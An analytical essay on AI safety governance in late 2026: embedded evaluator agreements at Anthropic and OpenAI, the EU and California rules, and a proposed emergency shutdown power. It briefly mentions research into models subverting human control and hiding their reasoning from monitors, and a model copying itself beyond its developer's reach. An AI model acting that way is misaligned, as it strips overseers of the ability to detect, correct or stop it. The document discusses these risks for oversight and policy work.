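METR's earlier work suggests that it can expose weaknesses in a developer's risk assessment by publishing its reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers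 to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked ways in which AI could substantially speed up AI research.

In November, METR published its own estimate of that speed-up. After interviewing staff and studying internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates. METR's work began before the October agreement and was separate from it.

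METR has shown that it will publish findings a developer may not welcome. Anthropic can decline to extend METR's access, and the main deterrent is that doing so soon after a critical report would look bad.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and the agreements differ considerably. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

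Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will see the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

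Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. That restriction matters because a safety promise is most useful before release, and customers may already be using a model by the time Transluce can publish its findings about it. Transluce can still disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

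Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look at whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain these limits in public as essential to the deal.

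METR will first examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. The two still had only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of the monitors themselves. Goodfire, whose role is mostly advisory, will analyse what happens inside the models during training.

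The published terms don't let any of the four block a release, a training run or the use of a model inside the company. But Transluce will advise a body that can halt a release, the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can also bring it disputes about access or redactions.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority, and if it is short of time it may leave real authority to an assessor. But Transluce can't make the committee act, and customers can't see the full report to judge whether the committee should have acted. If Transluce found a serious fault in an unreleased model and the committee did nothing, the public might not find out from Transluce.

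The agreements also show how easily a developer can replace one promise with a weaker one. In September, Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the new agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the pledge that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly kept its commitments under the Accord, but he reads the company's silence about Altman's earlier promise as a sign that it is retreating from that promise.

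The Accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It is like the firm's bare promise to repay in the loan example. The Accord may still have some effect through reputation, since a president who helped negotiate it could embarrass a company that ignored it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cited the Accord when they announced their evaluators.

### The companies' reasons

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes private negotiations before these agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought much more control. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened with some evaluators, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately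 describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

The companies' main worry was that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. After METR's November report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave another reason for withholding information. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and make the risks worse.

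That argument is serious, since a report on a danger could leave the public worse off if it helped to spread the danger. But a company can also use the argument to hide almost anything, because the details that matter most for risk are often the most commercially valuable. Letting a second outsider, bound to secrecy, read the full report and judge whether the redactions are justified would address both concerns.

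However, neither trade secrets nor the roadmap argument explains why evaluators have no veto, since an auditor can block a model without publishing anything about it. A veto is most useful where the evidence has to stay secret, because customers who can't read the evidence can still see whether the auditor allowed the release.

The companies have said less about a veto. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it stressed that it remained responsible for the safety of its models, and that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. If an auditor had approved a model that later caused a disaster, the developer could try to shift the blame. The law could address this reasonable concern by keeping the developer fully liable for approved models.

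Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that embedded evaluation is new and has no agreed standards. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Given the earlier results, a developer should want to know an auditor's error rates before giving it a veto, and nobody knows them yet. Short pilots are a sensible way to learn, but they would be more convincing as a first step if the companies said what results would lead them to grant stronger rights.

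### Powers that developers did not grant

Governments have begun to restrict models without being asked to by developers. The US placed limits on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, in addition to the White House's order not to expand access to Mythos. A developer can't cancel such a restriction, but the government can, perhaps in exchange for something unrelated to safety. A bank that relies on the restriction therefore has to predict the government's behaviour as well as the developer's.

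The European Commission has a more formal power under the EU's AI Act, which it has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can evaluate it and, if it finds a serious risk, tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

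The maximum fine for an override rises with the company's turnover, and could reach €1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion. If the fine were the only consequence, it would deter that developer from releasing an unsafe model expected to earn €1 billion, but not one expected to earn €5 billion.

The Act also allows something close to a voluntary veto. Once the Commission has raised a concern, the developer can offer to take specific safety measures, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The developer then can't withdraw its promise when the temptation grows, just as it couldn't under a veto in the release game. But this can happen only after the Commission has found a possible danger, so it does little for a bank that has to decide before the model exists.

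American states have mostly asked developers for information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

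Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, that is far too little to outweigh a strong incentive to break the framework. The developer can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a developer to break a promise secretly but does little to deter it from doing so openly.

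One proposed federal framework would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. It also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors, because with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent. By contrast, a commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomes the FRONTIER Act partly because the bill would create a market for verification, which would move expertise out of the AI companies.

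Even if CAISI had a veto, it would be seriously weakened by a deadline after which the developer could release the model without approval. An unsafe model released because the review ran late harms the bank as much as one that the evaluator wrongly approved. A developer could even cause the delay by answering questions slowly or submitting several models at once. Barring release until the review is finished would give the developer a strong reason to cooperate, but an understaffed agency could then hold up safe models for months.

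### California's proposed shutdown power

In November 2026, a panel of four experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown of an AI system if its developer refused to contain it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they could shut them down. This requirement partly answers Congressman Lieu's objection that a company might not be able to control its own models.

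Unlike a veto over releases, a shutdown power covers models already in use. But it may not make the developer's promise more believable. Suppose that in the release game the state shuts down an unsafe model halfway through, so the developer earns 2 from it instead of 4 and the bank loses 10 instead of 20. The developer still gains by releasing an unsafe model, so it releases every model. The bank knows this but cooperates anyway, because it now expects 4.2 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 from cooperating.

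Both companies gain, but the developer's promise still has no credibility. Safety may even get worse, because without the shutdown power the bank would have refused and used no unsafe model, whereas now 30% of the models it adopts are unsafe until the state steps in. A fine of just over 2 for every emergency shutdown would solve this problem in the example, because the developer would no longer profit from an unsafe release. The state would also have to act quickly, because a shutdown order could come too late if a model did most of its damage within minutes or had copied itself to computers that the developer didn't control.

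Under the panel's other proposals, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers, as the regulator in Gujarat did. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI, which would give it some control over a model's development before anyone decides whether to release it.

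The table lists the main arrangements and proposals as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Arrangement | What the holder can stop | Who can undo it | Model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI | Releases by either company, on paper | The two companies, which reportedly bypassed it | Override that costs less than the temptation |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Releases | OpenAI, at the risk of a dispute with the state | Package veto held by a party with similar preferences |
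| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Nothing, since no outsider has a right under it | Anthropic | Time-inconsistent plan |
| METR at Anthropic | Nothing, but it can publish | Anthropic, by ending access | Publication as a challenge |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nothing, but it can publish in part and report to the committee | OpenAI, by refusing access or a second assessment | Advice to a veto holder |
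| White House Accord | Nothing | Any company that signed it | Promise without a penalty |
| White House order on Mythos | Wider access to the model | The federal government | Item veto |
| European Commission's powers | Sale or continued use in the EU | EU lawmakers; a developer can defy an order and risk a fine | Veto with a costly override |
| California's shutdown proposal | A dangerous system already in use | Not yet law | Shutdown after release |

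Several of these entries may soon be out of date. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and a shutdown power. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is moving to the US Congress and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there. Amodei's outline would go further than any announced evaluator agreement by letting the federal government block a model before release. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.
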